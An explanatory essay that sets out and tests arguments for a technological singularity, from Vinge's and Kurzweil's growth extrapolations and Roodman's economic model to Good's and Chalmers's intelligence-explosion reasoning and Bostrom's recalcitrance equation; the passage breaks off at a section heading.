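# Arguments for a technological singularity and the premises they depend on

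## What is a technological singularity, and what must an argument for one show?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which progress driven by artificial intelligence (AI) accelerates so much that it breaks the continuity of human history. The past would no longer be even a rough guide to the future, because machines would be making discoveries and building better machines at a pace no human institution has ever had to deal with. Computer scientists, philosophers and economists have argued over the idea for more than sixty years.

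They have also used the word for several different things. Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who organised conferences and a book on the subject, recalled that by 2009 his group still could not tell which arguments the critics were attacking. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, attributes much of the debate's bitterness to that confusion.

### Where the word comes from

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, first published the idea in January 1983, in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* (listed in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*). He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) quotes the passage in *Will AI kill us all—or just make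 mathematicians obsolete?* and traces today's warnings of extinction by AI back to it.

Vinge gave his reasoning ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Much of his argument is about speed. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads. Machines that ran such trials even faster would surpass humans by about as much as humans surpass other animals, and they could use that advantage to make still more intelligent successors. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

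Vinge was not the first to speak of a singularity. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam described a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technical change, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge quoted the remark but thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essential feature of a singularity. Without it, he expected only more technical riches than people could properly absorb.

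In mathematics, a singularity is often a point where a quantity becomes infinite, and some authors use the word in that sense when they write about technology. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) explained that he had borrowed from mathematics the idea of a place where some regularity breaks down, and from physics the idea of a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. Neither idea requires anything to become infinite. The objection that infinite progress is physically impossible therefore applies to a claim that hardly anyone makes.

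### Three uses, and several more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted talk of the singularity into three schools.

One school uses "singularity" to mean the steady acceleration of technology. On this view, technical advances speed up later ones, so technology changes faster now than it did 500 years ago, and people who expect the next few decades to resemble the last few will underestimate how much changes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate. This version depends on the overall trend, and no particular machine matters much to it.

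Another school uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965, reasoning that designing machines itself requires intelligence.

The remaining school, Vinge's, uses "singularity" to mean a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it will move, you would have to play at its level. By the same reasoning, nobody can foresee what minds far above the human level would do. The example also shows a weakness in the stronger form of the claim, since someone who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will beat an amateur. The idea of a horizon also describes only what a singularity would be like for the people facing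 it and gives no reason to expect one.

The modest forms of these claims support one another, but the bold forms conflict, as Yudkowsky pointed out. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer hardware doubles about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. This contradicts the claim that we can't predict what happens after such AI arrives. The forecast also assumes that superhuman designers would improve hardware at the same rate as human ones, which anyone who believes in an intelligence explosion will deny.

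Recursive self-improvement is a broader notion than an intelligence explosion, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. It covers any process in which AI contributes to building more capable AI, whether or not people take part and whether or not progress accelerates. Klainerman lists some systems that improve themselves in some sense. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, within a learning framework that people designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own coding software and tests the changes on programming benchmarks. AlphaEvolve proposes changes to algorithms, including some that help train its underlying language model. The last two clearly meet this broad definition, but neither amounts to an intelligence explosion. Klainerman, a sceptic, sees nothing in them close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

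His own standard is a system that keeps improving without continuing human intervention, given only computing resources, power and data. That may be more than a singularity requires. If progress accelerated far enough with people still involved, the break in history would still occur.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature. Besides the three above, he found technology that speeds up the making of better technology, the mere arrival of superintelligence (minds far beyond the human level), a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by rising complexity, and progress that becomes literally infinite. The ninth is an inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean. Sandberg thought the nine fell mostly into the three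 groups Yudkowsky had described.

AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, calls the use of the word "singularity" inconsistent and reports that researchers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) have largely dropped it. Heads of AI companies still use the idea. Klainerman quotes Elon Musk saying in February 2025, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman of OpenAI saying four months later that we had already passed it. To check such statements, we need to know what a singularity would have to involve.

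### A test with three parts

The editors of a 2012 collection of essays for and against the idea looked for whatever all the accounts had in common. Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, settled on acceleration of some quantity, together with a discontinuity in human history. The philosopher David Thorstad has since turned this into a test. According to Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a singularity hypothesis has to do three things:

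1. name a quantity;
2. claim that the growth of this quantity accelerates;
3. claim that the accelerating growth breaks the continuity of human history.

Choosing a quantity to measure is difficult. Kurzweil has used computations per second per dollar, and the futurist Alvin Toffler used the total output of goods and services. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams, in 1904, derived a law of acceleration from the doubling rate of coal extraction and extended it to human thought. He expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Coal is easy to weigh, but its output tells us little about the future of ideas. Intelligence plainly matters to history, but nobody agrees on how to measure it. Thorstad mentions a claim that machine intelligence grew by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, and reasonably asks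 what "intelligence" would have to mean for that number to be true and still support the conclusion.

"Accelerates" also needs a careful definition, because people use it for different shapes of growth. The difference is easiest to see if each starts at 1 and grows for five steps.

| Growth | Rule | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
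| Exponential | double | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Super-exponential | multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |

Linear growth adds the same amount each time, so it does not accelerate. Exponential growth adds a larger amount each time but always rises by the same percentage, which is 100 per cent per step in the table. It accelerates if you measure growth in amounts, but not if you measure it in percentages. Super-exponential growth accelerates by both measures, because the percentage also rises without bound (100 per cent, then 200, then 300).

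A more extreme variety, singular growth, reaches infinity at a finite date. If a quantity takes one year to double, then half a year, then a quarter, and so on, any number of doublings fits within two years. Thorstad cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months. After 17.9 months a machine is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and at 18 months its intelligence would become infinite. No real machine will do that, so the model is best read as one that might describe the world for a while but must stop doing so before that date. Sandberg defends models of this kind on those grounds.

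Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years even with a doubling every two years. He concludes that an intelligence explosion usually requires faster than exponential growth. But with a doubling every three months, the same increase takes only two and a half years, even though the percentage growth rate stays constant. The shape of the curve therefore matters less than people in the debate sometimes assume, because the speed and duration of growth also matter.

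Many forecasts have been wrong about how long rapid growth would last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known 1960 model it would become infinite in 2026 if the pattern held. The pattern did not hold, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the total would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad argues that an advocate of the singularity has to show why rapid growth would continue across several further orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that rapid growth so far is not enough to show this.

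### Growth without a break

Even growth that lasts may change very little. Suppose a family took 72 photographs in 1995 on film, 360 in 2005 with a digital camera, and 3,600 in 2015 with phones. The quantity is clear, and its growth accelerates in both absolute and proportional terms, with a fivefold rise in the first decade and a tenfold rise in the second. Yet the family's life goes on much as before. It has no more evenings for looking at pictures than it had in 1995, and its jobs, rent and school runs do not depend on how many it takes. To infer a break in the family's history, we would need a further premise connecting the number of photographs to the rest of its life, and no such premise is true. Arguments about AI also need a premise of this kind. Even if research software doubled in efficiency every few months, an argument would still have to show how this would change medicine, factories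 or governments.

The physicist Eric Chaisson disputes the break for a different reason. According to Eden, Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may well come. He denies only that this step would be more important, on a cosmic scale, than earlier arrivals of new complex systems. He may be right, but the definition concerns human history, and an event can break the continuity of human history even if it is ordinary in the history of the universe. Vinge chose the rise of humankind as his closest comparison because it changed so much for everything else alive at the time.

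Thorstad, like many defenders of the singularity hypothesis, takes it to require machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. That demanding requirement makes the hypothesis easier to doubt. Many machines of merely human ability, which people could copy at will, might also transform the pace of events, and Sandberg's survey of growth models found that copyable minds would make extremely rapid growth likely. An objection to vastly superhuman intelligence does not rule out that possibility.

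The break need not be sudden. Vinge contrasted a hard takeoff, perhaps shorter than 100 hours and without obvious precursors, with a soft one that lasts years and whose beginning and end people might still dispute. In a soft takeoff, executives and sceptics could each have some evidence for their view of whether it had begun.

Machines could also become superhuman without any acceleration in progress, a scenario Sandberg calls linear takeover. Suppose that human ability stays at 100 on some scale, while machine ability starts at 10 and gains 10 points a year. The machines look unimpressive for most of a decade, then pass through the narrow band of human abilities within a year or two and keep improving. This would feel like a leap to observers, even though the rate of improvement never changed. Such a takeover falls short of a singularity unless, once the machines are ahead, progress begins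 to run at their pace and speeds up.

### Five routes

Vinge's 1993 essay listed several ways to reach superhuman intelligence, including two that enhance humans, either by linking them more closely with computers or by improving their intellect biologically. Other authors add uploading, the reproduction of a human brain in software. Eden treats human enhancement as a separate singularity, with different causes and usually a better outcome. Brain enhancement and uploading are left out here because the subject is progress in AI.

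The five remaining routes overlap, and many people believe in more than one, but each has a main premise that could be false even if the others are true.

| Route | What grows | Main premise |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run acceleration | The overall pace of technological change | The speeding-up visible in the history of technology will continue long enough to transform human life. |
| Machines designing machines | The capability of each new generation of AI | Each generation can design a successor that is better by enough to keep the process going. |
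| Speed of thought | The amount of thinking done in a day | Human thought runs at a nearly fixed speed, machine thought can run far faster, and faster thought means faster progress. |
| Quantity of research labour | The amount of research work that AI systems can do | AI research labour can grow far beyond the human research workforce, and the extra work yields extra progress. |
| Removal of people from the loop | The number of research cycles completed in a year | Waiting for people is what mainly holds research back, and AI systems can do without them. |

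## Does the long-run acceleration of technology point to a singularity?

The oldest way to argue for a singularity is to extend a curve. Henry Adams did it with coal, and later authors have done it with computing power, population and economic output. Whichever curve they choose, they need three premises:

1. A measured quantity has accelerated for a long time.
2. The cause of the acceleration will persist for long enough to carry the quantity far beyond its present level.
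3. The quantity tracks machine intelligence, or something else that would transform human life.

Historical data can show whether a quantity has accelerated. We also need a theory of what caused the acceleration to know whether it will continue and whether it has much to do with intelligence.

### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, in instructions per second per $1,000. The points curved upwards on a scale where exponential growth appears as a straight line. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

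He also claimed that technology as a whole was speeding up, with the rate of progress doubling every decade. This is much harder to check, because nobody has a unit of progress, so the curve for computers is better evidence. Lists of great inventions also tend to include too many recent ones, since the people who compile them know more about those.

Kurzweil's explanation is feedback: better computers help engineers to design still better ones. He gave the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Then W grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil added that spending on computers also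 rises exponentially, so that

dW/dt = k · e^(ct) · W

where t is time and k and c are constants. The percentage growth rate, k · e^(ct), now rises exponentially too. He called the result double exponential growth.

Growth of this kind is super-exponential but not singular. Kurzweil, the person most closely associated with the word "singularity", thought a mathematical singularity unlikely. He considered equations for singular growth but doubted them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. The philosopher Toby Ord points this out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of feedback in AI research.

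Kurzweil expected change so fast that people with unenhanced brains could no longer follow it. His equation does not produce growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, a point some critics have missed. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that Kurzweil's reasoning soon becomes absurd if progress doubles in fourteen years, then in seven, and so on. Growth would become infinite if the doubling time kept halving like that, but in Kurzweil's equation it does not.

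His best-known predictions are for 2029 and 2045. By 2029, he says, an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). By 2045, he expects people to have merged with machines and multiplied their intelligence a billionfold, which he calls the singularity.

### How much computing does a mind need?

To predict when machine intelligence will arrive from the trend in computing power, a forecaster has to estimate how much computing a mind requires. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, which scientists understand fairly well. He wrote that it detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain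 is about 100,000 times larger, which gives 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec extrapolated the historical fall in computing costs and concluded that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s.

He thought chess supported the estimate. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power he attributed to a brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the agreement adds little support for the estimate.

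The estimates have also varied widely. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his first figure, from the 1970s, was one trillion operations per second. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got ten trillion, and later he scaled by volume and got 100 trillion. Kurzweil's 2001 figure was 200 times higher than that, because he counted every connection between neurons.

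Kurzweil replied that even large errors of this kind shift the date by only a few years. A factor of 200 is less than eight doublings, so with a doubling every year it shifts the date by less than eight years. The reply works only if doublings stay that fast. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) puts the historical pace of Moore's law at 20 to 30 per cent a year, which means a doubling every 2.6 to 3.8 years. At that pace, the same error would shift the date by 20 to 29 years. The paper may not be measuring quite what Kurzweil measured, but its figure is much slower than annual doublings that keep getting quicker.

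A more basic objection is that computing power is not intelligence. Moravec heard it early on from his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who believed in the 1970s that existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought the history of AI was evidence against this, because programs tended to improve when researchers got faster machines. For example, when computers ran at ten million instructions per second, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built descriptions of letter shapes. Above 100 million, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

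This is good evidence that slow hardware had been holding AI back. It does not show that fast hardware is enough, and Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He thought the most promising way to get the software was to scan the human brain, eventually with robots the size of blood cells, and copy its design. Today's leading AI systems came instead from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, which was closer to another route he had mentioned.

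That outcome does much to vindicate Moravec and Kurzweil, since training on this scale would have been impossible on the computers McCarthy considered sufficient. But cheaper computing was only part of the cause. Bigger budgets and better algorithms also contributed, and a curve for computing per dollar leaves them out. Growiec and Prettner note that the computing used to train leading AI models and the efficiency of their algorithms have both recently grown much faster than Moore's law.

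### S-curves and the rising cost of progress

Rabbits that arrive in a new country multiply exponentially until they run short of food. Many growth processes follow this pattern, called an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and then flattens. Anyone looking only at the steep part could mistake it for exponential growth that will continue.

Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, and he predicted that Moore's law would end no later than 2019. But he claimed that a new technology takes over when an old one approaches its limits, so computing as a whole continues to accelerate. Electromechanical calculators had given way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

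Moravec had a related reason to distrust predictions that progress would end. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers gave detailed arguments that chips could hardly get any smaller. Progress then sped up, partly because laboratories had been working on solutions for years.

So a flattening curve for one technology does not refute the argument. Yet four successful handovers are a small sample, and not a random one, since computing is famous because its growth continued. Ord observes that accelerating growth can be a good model across many orders of magnitude even if a limit eventually stops it. If the limit for machine intelligence is far above the human level, growth that follows an S-curve could still lead to a singularity.

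A more serious problem is that keeping the curve rising took more and more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working to improve it. They estimated the effective number of researchers behind Moore's law by dividing spending on chip research by the wages of skilled workers. Since the early 1970s, that number had risen about eighteenfold while Moore's law held at a steady pace, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of about eighteen.

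This undermines Kurzweil's equation, in which a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. The doublings in Moore's law continued only because companies hired ever more people to produce them, so a forecaster who extends the curve must explain where further eighteenfold increases in research effort will come from.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) offers the partial reply that falling returns to research need not stop growth from accelerating if a larger economy supplies enough additional researchers and equipment to compensate. This seems to have happened for most of history.

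### More people, more ideas

The economic version of the argument begins with population. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) combines two simple assumptions. The first is that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Everyone can use these inventions, because the cost of inventing something is the same however many people adopt it. The second assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that better technology makes populations larger rather than richer, since population grows until incomes fall back to subsistence level.

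The growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and the growth rate of population is proportional to that of technology. The growth rate of population should therefore be proportional to population, so when the number of people doubles, the percentage growth rate should double too. The following figures come from data Kremer compiled. Each growth rate is an average over the years up to the next date in his series.

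| Year | World population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

The prediction was roughly right until the 1960s. Between 1700 and 1900, for example, population and its growth rate both rose about two and a half times. Kremer also found that among societies with no technological contact with one another, technology and population grew faster in those that started with more people. This is valuable evidence because it tests the proposed cause as well as the shape of the growth curve.

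But between 1960 and 1980 population rose by almost half while its growth rate fell. Kremer could explain this with a more realistic version of his model, in which population takes time to catch up with technology. Incomes therefore rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children.

The failed 1960 forecast of an infinite population shows that an extrapolation can predict well for decades and still fail when this link breaks. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to 24 estimates of world population over about 2,000 years, and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday* (2026) reports that the curve was closer to the truth than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s, and that population fell behind it only around 1993. But the curve gave more than 25 billion people by 2020, whereas the United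 Nations estimate for 2024 was about 8.2 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today* (2026).

### Roodman's projection for the world economy

David Roodman, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, applied a similar idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His main series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The early figures are rough. For 10,000 BC, he multiplied an estimated population of four million by $400 per person, a standard figure for subsistence.

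At the core of Roodman's model is the equation

growth rate = s · Y^B

where Y is world output and s and B are constants that he estimated from the data. If B were zero, growth would be exponential. He estimated B at 0.55, which means that every doubling of output raises the percentage growth rate by about 46 per cent. Growth is then singular, and follows a curve called a hyperbola. Roodman also let random shocks disturb the path at every moment, to represent events such as plagues and wars, and hoped that this would make infinity possible but not inevitable.

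It made almost no difference. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of sixteen years either way, and the probability of output never reaching infinity was about 1 in 10^69. As Roodman acknowledges, the calculation doesn't account for the possibility that the model has the wrong structure.

A further test gives reason to doubt that the acceleration points to a singularity. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) repeatedly fitted the model to the data before a given year and compared its prediction with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, while all four values since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. The model underestimated the industrial revolution and then predicted more acceleration than has recently occurred.

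The slowdown in population growth helps to explain why. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote. His colleague Tom Davidson explained in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that if new ideas become harder to find, population must grow exponentially just to keep economic growth exponential. Growth accelerates only if extra output leads to extra people, and in rich countries it no longer does. This fits Davidson's (2021) observation in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that output per person in the most advanced economies had grown at a constant rate for 150 years.

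Roodman was not entirely persuaded by such explanations. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing steadily. He therefore thought it hard to rule out that the past two centuries were a temporary departure from the longer trend. But American population may be the wrong measure, because the United States can use inventions from everywhere, which is how Kremer explains Belgium's wealth.

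Population growth has paused before. In Kremer's data, world population was slightly lower in 1400 than in 1200, after the Mongol invasions and the Black Death, and then its growth accelerated again. But the present slowdown has a different kind of cause. Growth could recover once the invasions and plague had passed, but if people now have fewer children because they are richer, further economic growth will not bring the old pattern back.

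AI might revive the long-run acceleration of technology. Growiec and Prettner emphasise that computing hardware, unlike human brains, can grow as fast as people are willing to invest in it. If machines could do research as well as people, a larger economy could again produce more researchers, this time by building them. The historical record makes it plausible that growth would then accelerate, but it doesn't show whether such machines will arrive. The long-run curve is therefore a weak argument for a singularity on its own, because the trend won't resume without AI research labour.

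### How the dated forecasts have done

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Infinite population on 13 November 2026 | Wrong by a wide margin |
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years of 1993 | Missed in 2023, though his outer limit of 2030 has not passed |
| Kurzweil | AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 | Open |
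| Moravec | A $1,000 computer with the power of a brain by about 2030 | Open, and dependent on which estimate of the brain is right |
| Kurzweil | Singularity by 2045 | Open |
| Roodman's model | Infinite output, with a median date of 2047 | Impossible if taken literally, and growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts |

Vinge's thirty years ended without a machine that surpassed people in all areas, though his prediction may have been only slightly early. By 2026 AI systems could outperform most people at many kinds of intellectual work, and Growiec and Prettner report that some prominent researchers believe artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, has already arrived. Growiec and Prettner judge that its transformative effects on the economy are still to come. Ord describes AI systems that help write the code for their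 successors, but he regards the examples so far as minor and partial automation of AI research.

Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 looks much less eccentric than it used to. The forecasts that Growiec and Prettner collected for AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task range from 2027 to 2047, and the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2032 in April 2026. However, Kurzweil's wording sets a very high standard, because "everything" includes plumbing and nursing as well as programming.

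Long-range forecasts also tend to change. In 1974 Moravec thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build hardware to match the brain in about ten years. Thirty years later he expected a personal computer to match it around 2030. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because no such project took place and he had raised his estimate of the brain's power a hundredfold.

Even if human-level AI arrives by 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, that would not show that his method was sound, because so much of the progress has come from larger budgets and better algorithms. Human-level AI would also not be enough for a singularity, which Kurzweil himself expected to take another sixteen years.

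## If machines can design better machines, must intelligence explode?

If machines could do research, a growing economy could once again produce a growing supply of researchers. I. J. Good expected a more dramatic change, in which a single machine with more than human intelligence would be enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else. His argument takes up only a few lines, but it has several steps:

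1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine can design a better one in turn, and so on.
6. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

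Good skipped step 4, which the philosopher David Chalmers later supplied. It follows from the earlier steps. But people did not design the second machine, so outperforming human designers no longer guarantees that it can design a machine better than itself. To reach step 5, we also have to assume that a more intelligent machine is always a better designer than the one before.

Even then, step 6 doesn't follow, because each machine might design a slightly better one for ever while the improvements became so small that intelligence hardly rose. Good also needed the unstated premise that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy.

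### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument so that opponents would have to say which part they rejected. He used "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises were:

1. Absent defeaters, people will build human-level AI before long.
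2. Once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.

"Before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" meant within decades, so the argument doesn't require anything like Vinge's takeoff in 100 hours.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples would be a nuclear war or a decision to stop creating them. But if progress ended because no human or machine could design anything better, that would not count as a defeater, and the argument would be wrong.

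Chalmers accepted premise 1 for two main reasons. The brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to reproduce what it does. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it faster. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, though he said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. Progress in AI since 2010 has made this premise much easier to accept.

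Premise 2 depends on people building the first human-level AI with what Chalmers called an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce a genius. Copying a brain into software has a similar drawback, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. However, programmers can usually improve a learning algorithm, and today's leading AI systems come from machine learning.

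Premise 3 repeats Good's argument, but Chalmers stated the assumption it was missing, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called this the proportionality thesis.

Suppose that people have an intelligence of 100 on some scale and the best machine they can build has 110. That machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are, so according to the thesis the best machine it can build is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best they can build, which makes it at least 121. The machine after that can have at least 133, and so on.

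In symbols, let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and let G′(x) be the intelligence of the best system that x can create. The thesis says that whenever a is more intelligent than b,

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

If people can create something more intelligent than themselves, each later generation can then match or exceed the percentage gain of the first.

The thesis only has to hold until machines reach AI++. If AI++ requires a hundredfold increase in intelligence, 49 generations are enough, each 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. The thesis also only has to hold for one kind of machine that people can build.

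### Two series of machines

The following table shows why the proportionality thesis matters. Both series start at 100 and improve by 10 per cent in the first generation. The gain stays at 10 per cent in one series, while in the other each percentage gain is 80 per cent of the one before.

| Generation | Constant gain | Intelligence | Shrinking gain | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 110 | 10% | 110 |
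| 2 | 10% | 121 | 8% | 119 |
| 3 | 10% | 133 | 6.4% | 126 |
| 4 | 10% | 146 | 5.1% | 133 |
| 5 | 10% | 161 | 4.1% | 138 |
| 6 | 10% | 177 | 3.3% | 143 |
| 7 | 10% | 195 | 2.6% | 147 |
| 8 | 10% | 214 | 2.1% | 150 |
| 9 | 10% | 236 | 1.7% | 152 |
| 10 | 10% | 259 | 1.3% | 154 |

The first series passes 10,000 at the 49th generation. The second never exceeds 163, so there is no explosion, even though every machine in it designs a better successor, as Good said.

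The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes the same objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He points out that a system could improve itself infinitely many times without ever doubling its intelligence, if each improvement were half the size of the last. He thinks AI systems usually become harder to improve after easy early gains.

Yampolskiy (2017) replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* that shrinking gains can still add up to an unlimited total. For example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually exceeds any number, but it takes more than 12,000 terms to exceed 10. Intelligence that grew like this would have no upper limit, but it wouldn't explode.

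Yampolskiy's better reply is that improved machines might find more valuable kinds of improvement. Chalmers also thought that a 10 per cent gain in ability might lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by much more than 10 per cent. That could happen, but it depends on how hard AI research is, which we can't establish by reasoning about the word "intelligence".

The time each generation takes matters too. If each machine took twice as long as its predecessor to design a successor, progress would soon become very slow, even with a constant gain of 10 per cent per generation. Chalmers expected generations to get shorter, because later machines would run on faster hardware.

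### Bostrom's version

Nick Bostrom treated the difficulty of improvement as a separate quantity. Thorstad gives the equation from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the AI does the design work itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. Whether intelligence explodes then depends on recalcitrance.

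| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Intelligence grows at a rate proportional to | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| rises in proportion to I | a constant | Linear |
| stays the same | I | Exponential |
| falls in proportion to 1/I | I² | Singular |

Bostrom's model in which intelligence approaches infinity at 18 months uses the last row. He defended it by supposing that fairly constant human effort had been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and software advances. If the same effort keeps producing larger gains, each unit of gain must be taking less effort.

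Thorstad rejects both assumptions. The effort behind Moore's law rose about eighteenfold instead of staying constant, and doubling a computer's capacity does not double its intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

His first point weakens the case for an explosion less than it seems to. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times in fifty years, from 3,500 to 114 billion, while research effort rose only eighteenfold. Doubling the number of transistors took much more research than it used to, but adding any given number took much less. Bostrom defined recalcitrance per unit of improvement, so by his definition the recalcitrance of hardware fell enormously. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his second point, that intelligence has grown far more slowly than hardware.

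Bostrom also suggested several ways AI might improve quickly. It could absorb a whole library, run on more hardware, or benefit from a single missing software insight. Thorstad finds the first two plausible but doubts that they would cause an explosion. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, he says, and our progress from it has been limited. That may underrate Bostrom's foresight, since AI did improve greatly by training on huge amounts of text. But a system can't gain a second time from reading everything people have written. Thorstad says the appeal to a missing insight merely restates the hope that an explosion will occur.

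### Does capability keep up with computing power?

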